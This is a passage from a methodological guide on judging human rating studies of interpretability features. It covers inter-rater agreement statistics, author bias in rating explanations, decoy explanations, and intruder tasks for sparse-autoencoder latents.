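| Behaviour | Average agreement | Alpha |
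|---|---|---|
| Refers explicitly to a relationship between human and AI | 95.57% | 0.101 |
| Claims a personal history | 87.45% | 0.616 |

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most behaviours were absent far more often than present, and that alpha is sensitive to this imbalance. This is true, but the low value is still informative. If the agreement figures are averages over pairs of raters, the first row implies that only about 2.5% of answers were "yes", and that when one rater said "yes", a second rater agreed only about one time in eight. Nearly all of the 95.57% was agreement that the behaviour was absent. For personal history, about a fifth of answers were "yes", and a second rater agreed with a "yes" about 70% of the time.

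If raters in a feature study call 97% of features interpretable, they will agree on most features even if they disagree about which ones are uninterpretable. It is therefore useful to also report how often a second rater confirms the less common answer.

### Nine raters with an alpha near zero

Restricted range can explain a low alpha, but it is sometimes just an excuse. A rating study by Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, is a good test case. They built a system that stores statistics about the parts of a neural network in structured records called Manifestation Units, which a chatbot uses to answer questions such as what a given unit detects. The raters judged the chatbot's answers rather than the features themselves, but the scale and the reported statistics are similar.

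The study covered two networks, one that compresses and reconstructs pictures of faces and one that sorts pictures into ten classes. Nine raters judged the answers about each network on seven criteria, including whether an explanation was easy to understand, correct and trustworthy. The scale ran from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and the criteria don't specify what evidence would justify a 3 or a 4. Averaged over the seven criteria, the results were:

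| | Face network | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| Exact agreement | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Within-one agreement | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.021 | −0.009 |
| Intraclass correlation, one rater | .066 | .060 |
| Intraclass correlation, mean of nine raters | .377 | .353 |

Chouman and colleagues argue that the raters agreed well in practice. Their main reasons are that most ratings were within a point of each other and that experts were consistently stricter than beginners, which lowers alpha even if everyone ranks the answers in the same order.

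The within-one figure is weak evidence, because raters who ignored the answers could produce it. As an invented example, suppose each rater picks marks at random, with a 5% chance of a 2, 25% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 30% of a 5. The mean rating is then 3.95, exact agreement is 31.5% and within-one agreement is 78%, which are almost the same as the real figures for the face network. The paper gives only averages and box plots, so the real ratings may well have been distributed differently. But an alpha near zero means that two ratings of the same answer were about as far apart as two ratings of different answers.

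The difference between experts and beginners is real but too small to explain the low alpha. Experts gave the face network's answers 3.76 on average and beginners gave them 4.17. For the classifier, the averages were 3.75 and 4.40. We can estimate how much this contributes to the disagreement:

- For the face network, 46.3% of rater pairs differed by exactly one point and 21.6% by two or more. The average squared difference was therefore at least 0.463 + 4 × 0.216, or about 1.33.
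- If the nine raters included three beginners, three intermediates and three experts, the gaps between the group averages contribute about 0.10 to that figure, or at most 7%.
- The same calculation for the classifier gives at most 12%.

Removing this share of the disagreement would still leave alpha at roughly 0.1 or lower for both networks, so most of the disagreement must come from something other than a constant difference between the groups.

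The groups also did not rank the criteria as consistently as the paper claims. It states that all groups rated coherence and specificity highest, but in its table for the classifier, beginners rated comprehensibility and correctness highest and trustworthiness third. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all raters rank the criteria identically and 0 when their rankings have nothing in common, was .260 for the face network and only .083 for the classifier. The expertise explanation could be tested more directly by computing alpha within each group, or by using an intraclass correlation that ignores constant differences between raters. The paper's reliability tables include neither.

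A likelier explanation is that the answers didn't differ much. The chatbot built them all from the same kind of record, and over 94% of the statistics it quoted were correct, according to an automatic check. If the answers were equally good, raters could have agreed on the average score but would have had little basis for agreeing on which answers were better. But the table would look the same if raters had ticked "agree" out of politeness. Mixing in a few deliberately wrong answers would have shown which explanation was right.

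The damage to the paper is limited because its main claims rest on automatic tests and experiments on the networks, and it describes the human ratings as a sanity check. The ratings don't support statements about which answers were better. They also give only weak support to the overall average of 4 out of 5, because nothing shows what score a bad answer would get.

### What the usual cut-offs mean

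By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is good enough for firm conclusions, and an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80 is good enough only for tentative ones. Observed disagreement is a fifth of what would be expected by chance at 0.80, and a third at 0.667. Both thresholds come from content analysis and are judgements about how much noise researchers should tolerate, not mathematical results.

Rating noise is easier to picture in points on the scale. Suppose a study's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 (an invented value). With an interval alpha of 0.667, one person's rating of a feature will typically differ by about 0.7 points from the average a very large panel would give. With an alpha of 0.80, the typical error is about 0.5 points. Errors of either size may be acceptable for comparing two methods over a hundred features, but they are too large to justify saying that one feature is clearer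 than another because a single rater gave it a 4 and the other a 3.

Researchers also apply the cut-offs inconsistently. Chouman and colleagues say that values below 0.667 allow tentative conclusions, but by convention only values above 0.667 do. Ibrahim and colleagues call anything below 0.67 poor and anything from 0.67 to 0.79 moderate. Hughes uses older labels, under which any value from 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". An alpha of 0.65 could therefore be called poor agreement in one paper and substantial in another. Zapf and colleagues advise caution with any general cut-off, because these coefficients depend strongly on how common each category is.

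The best protection is to choose the threshold before seeing any ratings, as Joshi and colleagues did. They required an ordinal alpha above 0.6 for two classifications. Alpha was 0.66 (interval 0.53 to 0.77) for the kind of evidence a paper's method can provide, and 0.56 (interval 0.48 to 0.62) for the strength of the claim in the paper's wording. They reported that only the first met the threshold. If they had chosen the threshold afterwards, they could have defended 0.55 just as easily, and both classifications would have passed.

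The intervals make this verdict less certain, because the true value for the first classification could be below 0.6 and the true value for the second could be slightly above it. Zapf and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for demonstrating a certain level of agreement, under which the lower end of the interval has to exceed the threshold. Neither classification would have passed. Few small feature studies would pass either, but a study can still report that its alpha exceeded the threshold even though the lower end of the interval did not.

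A good panel can also fall below a fixed alpha threshold, as the second invented table shows. The analysis plan should therefore state what happens if nearly all the ratings fall on one or two points of the scale. For example, the plan could require that raters give low ratings to control dashboards, and could rule out ranking individual features.

### One rater or the whole panel

The two intraclass correlations for the face network, .066 and .377, come from the same ratings. The first is the reliability of one rater's mark, and the second is the reliability of the average of nine. Averaging helps because one rater's error partly cancels out another's. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement:

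*R* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the reliability of one rater, *k* is the number of raters and *R* is the reliability of their average. For comprehensibility, one of the seven criteria, the single-rater value for the face network was .046. With nine raters,

*R* = 9 × 0.046 / (1 + 8 × 0.046) = 0.414 / 1.368 = 0.30

and the paper reports .301. By the same formula, an average with a reliability of 0.80 would need 83 raters, so adding people is not a practical remedy for ratings this noisy. It works much better when raters already agree fairly well. If one rater's reliability is 0.60, the average of three reaches 0.82 and the average of five reaches 0.88.

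Krippendorff's alpha measures the reliability of a single rater's scores. A paper that reports an alpha of 0.60 for five raters may have more reliable averages than one that reports a reliability of 0.80 for the average of nine raters, since the latter corresponds to a single-rater reliability of only 0.31. Comparing two studies therefore requires knowing which kind of figure each one reports.

Which reliability figure matters depends on how the study uses its ratings. If it correlates each feature's average rating with an automated score, the reliability of the average matters. If it claims that the scale is clear enough for others to use, or if most features have only one rater, the single-rater figure matters. In an overlap design, where the whole panel rates only some of the features, the single-rater figure applies to the rest.

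The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all five misread an anchor in the same way, or share assumptions about what features should look like, adding more raters who do the same won't reduce the resulting error in their average.

### Finding the cause of a low alpha

The first step is to plot the ratings, with the features along the horizontal axis in order of median rating and a different symbol for each rater. With thirty features and a handful of raters, this takes a few minutes and often shows what is wrong. If all the symbols lie in a band at the top, the range is restricted and the raters may not be at fault. Otherwise, there are three common causes to look for.

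**If one rater is more lenient or stricter than the others**, that rater's symbols will lie above or below the rest across most of the plot. A study can check this by subtracting each rater's average from their marks, using only features that everyone rated, and recomputing interval alpha. In an invented example, raters A and B both give four features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater C gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Interval alpha is 0.79, and it rises to 1 after the subtraction. This is only a diagnosis, and the study should still report 0.79 as its result, because readers need to know how well the raters agreed when they used the scale as written.

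**An anchor is ambiguous.** The raters' written descriptions then match, but their disagreements cluster between the same two marks in the coincidence table. On the model scale from earlier, disagreements between 3 and 5 would suggest that raters distinguish narrow from broad descriptions differently. Two raters could both write "legal citations" for the invented citation feature and find that it fits all ten examples, yet one gives it a 5 because they consider the description narrow, while the other considers it broad and gives it a 3. An extra example in the instructions would probably fix this.

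**Some features have two patterns.** The plot will show symbols close together for most features and far apart for a few, and the descriptions of those few will differ. F9 could easily be one of these. The rater who gave it a 5 may have accepted two patterns joined by "or", the rater who gave it a 3 may have counted only the better one, and the third may have seen neither. If so, the rule about second patterns needs more emphasis. A paper may also report alpha without the disputed features, as long as alpha for the full set remains the main result.

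If the symbols are scattered and the descriptions have little in common, the raters may not have understood the task, or the features may have no pattern that people can see. Control dashboards and a few very obvious features can help distinguish these explanations. If raters agree only on the obvious features, the other features are probably unclear. If they disagree even on the obvious ones, the problem is probably the instructions.

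All of this is easiest during the pilot, when researchers can still change the wording. They should test the new wording on features that the raters haven't seen. If the raters discuss a feature and then rate it again, alpha will rise because they remember what they agreed on, even if the scale is no clearer. Once the main study has begun, a low alpha is one of its results. Researchers can discuss the disputed features afterwards and publish agreed marks, but the alpha they report should come from the marks that each rater gave alone.

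Researchers should never drop a rater to raise alpha. There is nearly always a rater whose removal would raise it, so the increase isn't evidence that the ratings are better. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, the seven models had an average pairwise kappa of 0.52 for the strength of claims. Keeping only the two that agreed best would have raised it to 0.71 without making any classification more accurate.

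A rater who disagrees with the others may also be right. Suppose two raters describe the citation feature as "court citations" and give it a 5, while a third recognises chemistry journals among the weaker examples and gives a lower mark for how well that explanation fits. Dropping the third rater would raise alpha by removing the only person who noticed the problem. A study can exclude raters for reasons unrelated to disagreement, such as giving high marks to most control dashboards or finishing thirty features in two minutes. The analysis plan should state these reasons in advance, and the paper should report alpha with and without the excluded raters.

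## When the authors write the explanations or do the rating

A high alpha may mean that the features are clear, or only that the raters think alike. The second possibility is a bigger worry when a paper's authors do the rating. They know what their method should find, they may have discussed the features for months, and high ratings help their paper.

In a rating study, authors can choose the features, write the explanations and give the ratings, and in a small team the same two people may do all three. Each role introduces its own errors, and fixing one kind can leave the others in place. For example, using outside raters does not correct the bias introduced when authors pick features that look good.

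### Choosing the features

Suppose a team skims 60 random latents, finds a clear pattern in half of them, and sends only those 30 to a panel. The panel may well rate all 30 as clear, and nobody could tell from the ratings that only half of the random latents had a clear pattern. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Replacing a latent because its dashboard "looks broken" or because it is "just punctuation" has the same effect on a smaller scale.

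Selection can change ratings a lot, even when it follows a sensible rule. In Marks and colleagues' study, latents from the profession circuit averaged 29 points higher than random latents, a bigger gap than the 20 points between random latents and random neurons.

Kissane and colleagues avoided this problem when estimating the share of interpretable latents by drawing 30 live latents at random from each SAE. They judged 60% to 97% of the sampled latents interpretable, depending on which of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers the SAE was trained on. For their case studies they picked latents that would illustrate a point, as nearly everyone does, so the random sample is a better guide to what a typical latent looks like.

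### Writing explanations for examples already seen

An author who writes an explanation after reading ten examples will choose words that fit those ten, and may then rate the explanation highly because it fits them. Readers can consider many patterns, such as a topic, a part of speech or a tone of voice. Suppose, as an invented example, that each pattern fits 30% of ordinary snippets. Any one pattern has about a 1% chance of fitting at least seven of ten random snippets, but with a hundred unrelated patterns, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. A description chosen this way could easily earn a 4 on the model scale and then fit only about three of the next ten snippets.

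Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how often people find patterns in random text. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. The annotators saw sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, others the most extreme sentences along a random direction in BERT's activation space, and others sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection of text a set came from, but not whether the sentences were random. The paper's wording is "we annotated", so they were presumably the authors. Two of them judged each set:

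| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

On average, a single annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. These patterns covered about five of the ten sentences, compared with about seven for neurons. Across six annotators, the number of patterns reported per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6, although some of that spread may be because they judged different sets.

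Annotators found patterns in random directions as often as they did in neurons, so a shared theme among a unit's strongest examples is poor evidence that the unit has a meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the way BERT places similar sentences close together, which makes the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another.

The patterns also changed with the dataset. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences described events on a particular date, such as talks in June 2006 about a new stadium for Everton, and the sentences from novels had characters taking things out of bags and pockets. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and advise researchers to use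 several datasets.

An author who had seen only the Quora questions would have explained neuron 221 as "questions about the meaning of songs". Any rater who saw the same ten sentences would have agreed, whether or not they had a stake in the paper. More strong examples from Quora would probably have fitted that explanation too.

Later work has mostly used more varied text, which should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token, using examples from the Pile, a dataset that combines many smaller ones. Each set of examples came from at least two of these smaller datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations are all in one kind of text. It could also occur with an SAE latent whose ten strongest snippets all come from legal websites.

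### Rating with the intended answer in mind

Someone who knows what an explanation was meant to say tends to read the examples charitably. Suppose the invented citation feature is explained as "citations of court decisions", and the highlighted token in one snippet is the abbreviated title of a chemistry journal. The person who wrote the explanation may count this as a fit because they meant citations in general, while an outsider who has only the written words will count it as a miss.

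Kissane and colleagues made this kind of judgement about their "board" latent, which is active when "black" recurs after "blackboard". In a million tokens, they found 68 places where this description applied but the latent was inactive. They read all 68 and concluded that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction there, often because the text contained a stronger case of the same copying for some other token. They may well be right, and they print two randomly chosen cases. But they made the exception after seeing the failures. It would be stricter to add the exception to the description and test the new version on fresh text.

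Kissane and colleagues expected their ratings to contain errors in both directions, because they might be overconfident about a latent that mixes several meanings, or miss an abstract pattern that is hard to see on a dashboard. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out. Suppose 24 of 30 latents are interpretable and the raters miss two of them, or one in twelve. The count of interpretable latents stays correct only if they also wrongly accept two of the other six, or one in three. The paper's confidence intervals don't account for either kind of error.

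Tian and colleagues also worked on the human evaluation in their 2025 feature-sensitivity study. According to the paper's contributions note, one author conducted the evaluation and another helped to annotate the data. The annotators didn't know which texts were real and which came from a language model, but the author who helped to annotate had also analysed how varied and original the generated texts were, and so may have recognised their style. The study's argument relied on people accepting the generated texts about as readily as real ones, which they did. The main text gives no figure for agreement between annotators, so readers can't tell how much the result depends on one person.

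A supplied explanation can also make a rater too strict. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed anchoring, the pull that a first suggestion has on later judgements. DECODE is an interface for checking language models' explanations of SAE latents. Three paid experts used it on a Gemma-2-9B SAE with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they could see activating examples and explanations from three language models, grouped by shared phrases.

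One expert read the grouped explanations before the examples. For one latent, the suggested phrase was "missing", so the expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation. The expert then looked more closely, saw that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and accepted the explanation. The same thing happened with two more latents. The other two experts, who formed their own idea from the examples first, did not show this pattern.

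Three latents and one expert are weak evidence, and this expert may have differed from the others in other ways. The mechanism is plausible, though, and affects people differently. An author who had written "missing" would have known that "citation omitted" counted. An anchored outsider can therefore rate an explanation too low, while its author rates the same explanation too high.

Suggestions can help a rater who goes back and checks them. Another expert, P1, could find no pattern in one latent's examples. P1 then took the idea of "careful examination of records" from the explanations, reread the examples and found several that didn't match it.

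The DECODE study also used an author as a rater. To create reference labels for scoring the experts, this author and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 each labelled 233 latents. The author then consulted the model's reasons and chose the final labels without seeing the experts' answers. Measured against these reference labels, the labels the experts assigned by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Mistakes by the author or the model could explain some of that shortfall, and Kim and colleagues say the reference labels reflect the author's interpretation rather than independent truth.

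### Agreeing with a co-author

Two authors who have worked on the same SAE for months share a vocabulary and habits. Suppose both have learned to ignore highlights on the first token of a document, which they call junk, and they rate eight features. For four of the features, six of the ten examples fit a narrow pattern and the other four are junk. Under the model scale, raters must count all ten examples, which gives a 3, but both authors leave out the junk and give a 5. They also agree on the other four features, rating them 4, 3, 2 and 1.

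The authors' alpha is 1. If an outsider joins the panel, follows the instructions and agrees with the authors about the other four features, interval alpha drops to 0.67. A reader who judged the panel by its alpha would prefer it without the outsider, even though the outsider is the only rater who used the scale as written.

The two raters in the study by Kissane and colleagues inspected each latent together, so nobody can calculate their agreement. Separate ratings would have been useful, even from co-authors. Co-authors have so much in common that they should agree easily, so low agreement would be a serious warning about the scale, though high agreement would be only weak evidence that it works.

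A larger panel can include authors without giving them much influence. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) did this in a study of exam marking, where the features were properties of a text rather than of a neural network. Five volunteers and two of the authors judged whether a student's answer contained a given idea fully, partly or not at all, for 50 pairs of answer and idea in each of three subject areas. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.67 and 0.72. The paper's intervals for these values, such as 0.672 to 0.680, are too narrow to reflect the uncertainty of a sample of 50.

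None of the seven annotators had seen the language models' labels, which the paper describes as "preventing any potential bias". This kept them from anchoring on those labels, but the two authors among them presumably knew better than the volunteers what the team meant by "partly", the hardest category for the models to match.

Only one of the 21 possible pairs among the seven raters consists of two authors, so the authors' shared habits can't have raised alpha much. In a panel of three with two authors, one pair in three would consist of authors. The paper reports one alpha for the whole panel in each area. Any study with a mixed panel can also take a few seconds to compute alpha for the non-authors alone and report it.

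### What author-raters do better

Authors' experience is a good reason to let them rate features. The raters in the study by Marks and colleagues tended to miss grammar, and one of the DECODE experts also said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Authors who have read hundreds of dashboards from the same SAE will know to check a token's position, the word before it or how a word splits into pieces.

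For example, a rater who doesn't know that language models copy from earlier text would see "black" highlighted in unrelated sentences and describe the "board" latent as "the word black". Kissane and colleagues knew to look for such copying.

They could also think of rival explanations and test them. One was that the latent was active whenever the model expected "board". They checked this with a test few outsiders would have thought of, a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a "chalk-", where the model expects "board" without having seen it earlier. The latent stayed inactive, but it became active when they put "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.

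Using authors also saves money because nobody has to recruit, train or pay them. But outside experts may cost less than many teams assume. Experts in the DECODE study earned $70 an hour. After a half-hour tutorial, they took 45 to 56 seconds per latent to judge whether the explanations fitted. At that speed, three experts could each judge 60 latents for about $300 in total, including the tutorials. If a careful rating took three minutes, the total would be about $735.

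The advantages of using authors outweigh their bias when a mistake will be found later or would affect both sides of a comparison equally. Authors are the right people to run a pilot, debug a dashboard, and decide which latents deserve an experiment. They can also rate features in a comparison between two methods if the blinding works, because a generous author will then be generous to both. Author ratings are least suitable for explanations that the raters wrote themselves and for headline claims such as "80% of our features are interpretable", because any generosity directly inflates the reported figure.

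Authors can also put much of their expertise into the explanation instead of the rating. Discovering what the "board" latent does took knowledge of language models, but any careful reader with long enough snippets can check the explanation "the second 'black' in a text that contained 'blackboard' earlier". If outsiders can't see a pattern even after reading the authors' description of it, either the description needs work or the pattern isn't there.

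### Remedies, from weakest to strongest

At minimum, a paper should state who chose the features, who wrote the explanations, who did the rating, and whether any rater had seen the features before, so that readers can decide how far to trust the ratings. Authors help readers more if they also publish the evidence. Kissane and colleagues put the dashboards for their 30 random latents from each layer of GPT-2 Small online, so a sceptic could rate all 360 again.

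Blinding removes one source of bias. Rajamanoharan and colleagues hid the type of SAE from their raters, and Liu and colleagues hid the automated scores. Blinding does little when authors rate only their own SAE, because they know where every dashboard comes from and that high ratings benefit them. Mixing in control dashboards with no real pattern, as the BERT study did with random sentences, lets the study hide which dashboards are controls.

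Raters can also judge the examples before they see any explanation. They write their own description and score the pattern, and can't change either once the explanation appears. Then they rate how well the explanation fits. Kim and colleagues recommend enforcing this order, based on what they saw with DECODE. Their interface placed the examples above the explanations, but the expert could still read the explanations first, so the software has to withhold them. This doesn't help raters who wrote the explanation, because they already know it.

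The person who wrote an explanation can still test it, using held-out examples they have never seen. They finalize the wording first, then a colleague or a script draws the new examples, and only those count toward the result. The new examples should cover the whole range of activations, and some should come from a different kind of text. Otherwise the test will miss an illusion like the one for neuron 221.

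Held-out tests also need false examples, on which the feature is inactive, and raters must not be able to identify these without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing, the automated test based on highlighted tokens. On 1,001 stored runs for latents from GPT-2 Small, a simple rule that didn't use the explanation reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on true and false examples, so guessing gives 0.5. The number and position of the highlights in the false examples followed a fixed scheme. A human rater could use the same cue, perhaps without noticing, and make a poor explanation look good.

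A stronger remedy is to have outsiders write explanations and compare them with the authors'. The largest such collection is MILANNOTATIONS, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced as training data for an automatic describer of neurons in image models. Three separate workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk described each of about 20,000 units. They saw the 15 images that most activated the unit, with the active regions highlighted, and summarised in one sentence what the regions showed. To qualify, they had to pick the best descriptions of two other neurons in a short test. Each description took about 30 seconds and earned 8 cents, so all 60,000 cost roughly $4,800 before any fees. Language models now write most explanations, but this design is still useful for checking a few dozen of them.

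The three workers often used very different words. For one unit they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus", which could all describe the same thing. An automatic measure of similarity between the descriptions averaged only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the model, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the workers saw different patterns.

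A better comparison is to show a new rater one explanation from the authors and one from an outsider, unsigned and in random order, and ask which better fits a set of held-out examples. If the outsiders' explanations do about as well, the pattern doesn't depend on the authors' perspective. If the authors' explanations do much better, they probably contain real expertise.

Outside raters have no personal stake in the result. *C²R* used three annotators from a university, who had high-school-level English and were paid the campus's standard rate for research participants. Each made 450 predictions about whether a latent would be active. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for writing explanations, recruited three annotators and didn't tell them which method had produced each explanation. They read an explanation, then chose which of two similar texts would activate the latent. With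 explanations from the paper's own method, they were right on an average of 43.67 out of 50 latents, where guessing would give 25. A test with right answers also leaves less room for generosity when authors do the rating themselves, as Paulo and Belrose did in their intruder task.

It isn't always obvious who counts as an outsider. A student whose supervisor is an author has a stake in the paper, and a friend who knows what result the team hopes for may have one too. The authors usually also write the instructions and choose what the dashboard shows, so their assumptions can influence the raters even if they never rate anything themselves.

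### Decoy explanations and a two-by-two estimate

A decoy explanation is one written for another feature but shown to the rater as if it described the feature being rated. Careful raters should give it a low mark. If they don't, their high marks for the true explanations are weak evidence that those explanations are accurate. Tian and colleagues used a related check, mixing in texts written for other latents instead of decoy explanations.

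The decoys have to be believable. Raters could reject "cooking instructions" after a glance at the citation feature's dashboard, but they would have to look at the highlighted tokens to reject "references to articles in chemistry journals". Researchers can find good decoys among the explanations of latents that are active in similar documents, but they have to check that each decoy is wrong. Raters should know that some of the explanations are false, but not how many.

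No rater should see the same dashboard with both the true explanation and the decoy, because comparing them would reveal the decoy. One solution is to make two lists of the same features. The first list gives true explanations for half of the features and decoys for the rest, and the second swaps them. Half of the authors and half of the outsiders then rate each list.

Suppose the average marks for fit, on a scale from 1 to 5, are as follows (all invented):

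| | True explanations | Decoys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Outside raters | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Authors minus outside raters | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The authors rate the true explanations 0.8 points higher than the outsiders do (4.4 versus 3.6). Some of that gap could be general leniency, which would also raise their ratings of the decoys. They rate the decoys only 0.1 points higher (2.1 versus 2.0), and subtracting this leaves an excess of 0.7 points.

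The 0.7 is the extra credit that authors give to true explanations in particular. It would be wrong to call all of it bias, because at least four other things could contribute:

- The authors may understand the features better and recognise a good fit that outsiders miss.
- The outsiders may be too strict, because the explanation contains jargon or because they search for its exact words, as the DECODE expert did with "missing".
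- Authors who wrote the explanations may remember them. They can then spot a decoy without reading the examples, which lowers their marks for decoys and widens the gap.
- Marks for decoys are already near the bottom of the scale, where leniency has less effect. A lenient group might add half a point to a middling explanation and almost nothing to a hopeless one, so subtracting 0.1 may not remove all the leniency.

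A third group of raters, outside experts who know the model well but had no part in the paper, can separate expertise from authorship. Suppose they give the true explanations 3.9 and the decoys 2.0, a difference of 1.9 (these numbers are also invented). Expertise would then account for about 0.3 of the 0.7 points, and the other 0.4 would come from having written the explanations or wanting them to be good. Including explanations that are half right would help with the last problem on the list, because their marks can go up or down.

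The estimate is also imprecise in a small study. If it comes from 40 features and the excess has a standard deviation of 1.5 across features, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.2. With only two authors, the estimate applies only to those two people, and another team might be much stricter or more generous with its own work. Subtracting 0.7 from the ratings in other papers therefore makes little sense. A study that has both sets of ratings should use the outsiders' 3.6 as its main result and report the authors' 4.4 beside it.

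The authors and the outsiders rate the same features, so the two-by-two comparison can't show whether the choice of features was biased. If the authors kept only the 30 clearest of 60 features, the outsiders' rating of 3.6 is too high as well.

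## Checking ratings against tasks with a right answer

A task with a right answer tests a claimed pattern more strictly than an opinion does. In one such task, raters look for the one snippet in five that doesn't activate the feature, and researchers know the answer because they have measured the activations. A generous rater can give any feature a 5, but that won't help them find the snippet. If they call a feature clear and then score poorly because they can't tell its activating examples from other text, they were mistaken about the feature.

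These tasks also have a known baseline, since someone guessing at random among five snippets will be right about 20% of the time. With ratings, a study needs control dashboards to learn what score raters give a meaningless feature.

Tasks with a right answer can only test narrow questions. A rater could pass every test on the invented semicolon feature without telling us whether semicolons are worth finding, and sorting snippets doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output. So these tasks work best as a check on ratings of the same features, not as a replacement for them.

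### Finding the intruder

The intruder task comes from research on topic models, which are programs that group words that tend to occur together in a collection of texts. Chang and colleagues introduced the original version in 2009. They showed people words from one topic plus a word that didn't belong, and asked them to find the odd one out. In an invented example, most people would pick "salmon" from "court, judge, salmon, appeal, verdict". If people can't find the intruder, the topic probably means little to them.

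Paulo and Belrose use whole snippets instead of single words because many latents are active on several tokens in a text. Each question takes five steps to build and answer:

1. Sort a latent's activations by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and pick one decile at random.
2. Draw four activating examples from that decile, each 32 tokens long, and highlight the tokens on which the latent is active.
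3. Draw an intruder from snippets that activate other latents but not this one. Highlight random tokens in it, about as many as in the real examples.
4. Show all five snippets in a numbered list, with no explanation of the latent.
5. Ask the rater for the number of the intruder.

A latent's score is the share of intruders the rater finds across many such questions. Drawing all four real examples from one decile lets researchers compare strong activations with weak ones.

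The test covered 56 latents from four SAEs, each trained on a different layer of SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model. Human accuracy averaged 65%, rising to 78% for the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30%, not much better than guessing, for one in seven.

Some correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If a rater recognises the intruder in a share *s* of the questions and guesses in the rest, accuracy is *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*). An accuracy of 65% then means the rater recognised about 56% of the intruders.

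The average score is more reliable than any single latent's score, because a person typically answered only 10 to 20 questions about each latent. If someone finds 10 of 15 intruders, the 95% Wilson interval for their accuracy runs from 42% to 85%, which is too wide to distinguish a fairly muddled latent from a very clear one.

Two people also took the test on a smaller set of 40 latents, with three to five questions per latent, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87, which is surprisingly high for so few questions. If the latents' true success rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an assumed value) and each person answered a different random set of four questions per latent, chance would limit the correlation to about 0.6. The two people may therefore have answered the same questions, in which case an unusually easy or hard question would have raised or lowered both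 scores.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five snippets activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile. If a latent meant exactly the same thing at every strength, nobody should do better than chance. In 51% of trials, Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, found a weak example among four of the strongest. It found a strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the strong example shows the pattern most plainly, so one of the weak examples looks like the odd one out. The strongest examples often differ visibly from the weakest, which is another reason to show raters both.

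### How a muddled feature can pass

Random intruders can make the test too easy. If four snippets activate the citation feature and the intruder comes from a cookery blog, a rater can pick it out just by noticing that the other four are legal texts, without noticing the citations. A paragraph from a court judgment that cites nothing would be a harder intruder, because the rater would have to notice that the other snippets contain citations.

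The highlights can also reveal the intruder, because its highlights fall on random tokens. If a latent is active on runs of neighbouring words, four snippets will have blocks of highlighted text and the fifth will have scattered highlights, so a rater could pick it out without reading the text. The automated fuzzing test had a similar flaw. A simple check is to replace all the letters with x's, keep the highlights, and see whether people still find the intruder more often than the 20% expected by chance.

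A feature with two patterns can do well too. If 60% of the activating examples for the invented weekday-and-bracket feature highlight a weekday and 40% a closing bracket, about half of all random draws of four contain three examples of one pattern and one of the other. A rater who is new to the feature then sees two odd snippets, the lone example and the intruder, and has to guess between them. In the other half, the intruder is the only snippet that doesn't share a pattern with another. The rater's accuracy would be about 75%, which would make the feature look fairly clear.

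By the tenth question, the same rater has probably learned that both weekdays and brackets belong, and may find every intruder from then on. This feature gets a 3 on the model scale from earlier, but an experienced rater's intruder score for it could match that of a perfectly clear feature. Paulo and Belrose recognised that people, unlike a model, carry information from one question to the next, so they mixed the latents to make consecutive questions about the same one rare. This helps, but people can remember a striking pattern for much longer than one question. A study with many raters could avoid the problem by giving each person only one or two questions per latent.

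### When authors take the test

The paper's authors took the test themselves. This matters less than it would for ratings, because the activations determine which answer is correct. Authors can't make a wrong choice right by reading an example charitably, and they can't set a lower standard for their own latents.

But the authors knew how their software built the intruders, including the random highlights, and an outsider would have had to work this out. They had also probably seen far more latents than most people, so outsiders might well score below 65%. Having right answers protects against generous scoring, but the test itself could still be easy, because the authors chose the length of the snippets and the source of the intruders, and both affect how hard it is.

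Outside raters could answer the same questions to show how much the authors' knowledge matters. If the outsiders scored 50% where the authors scored 65%, each figure would be valid for its own group, but the outsiders' score would be a better guide to what an ordinary reader can see in the latents.

### Choosing between two texts

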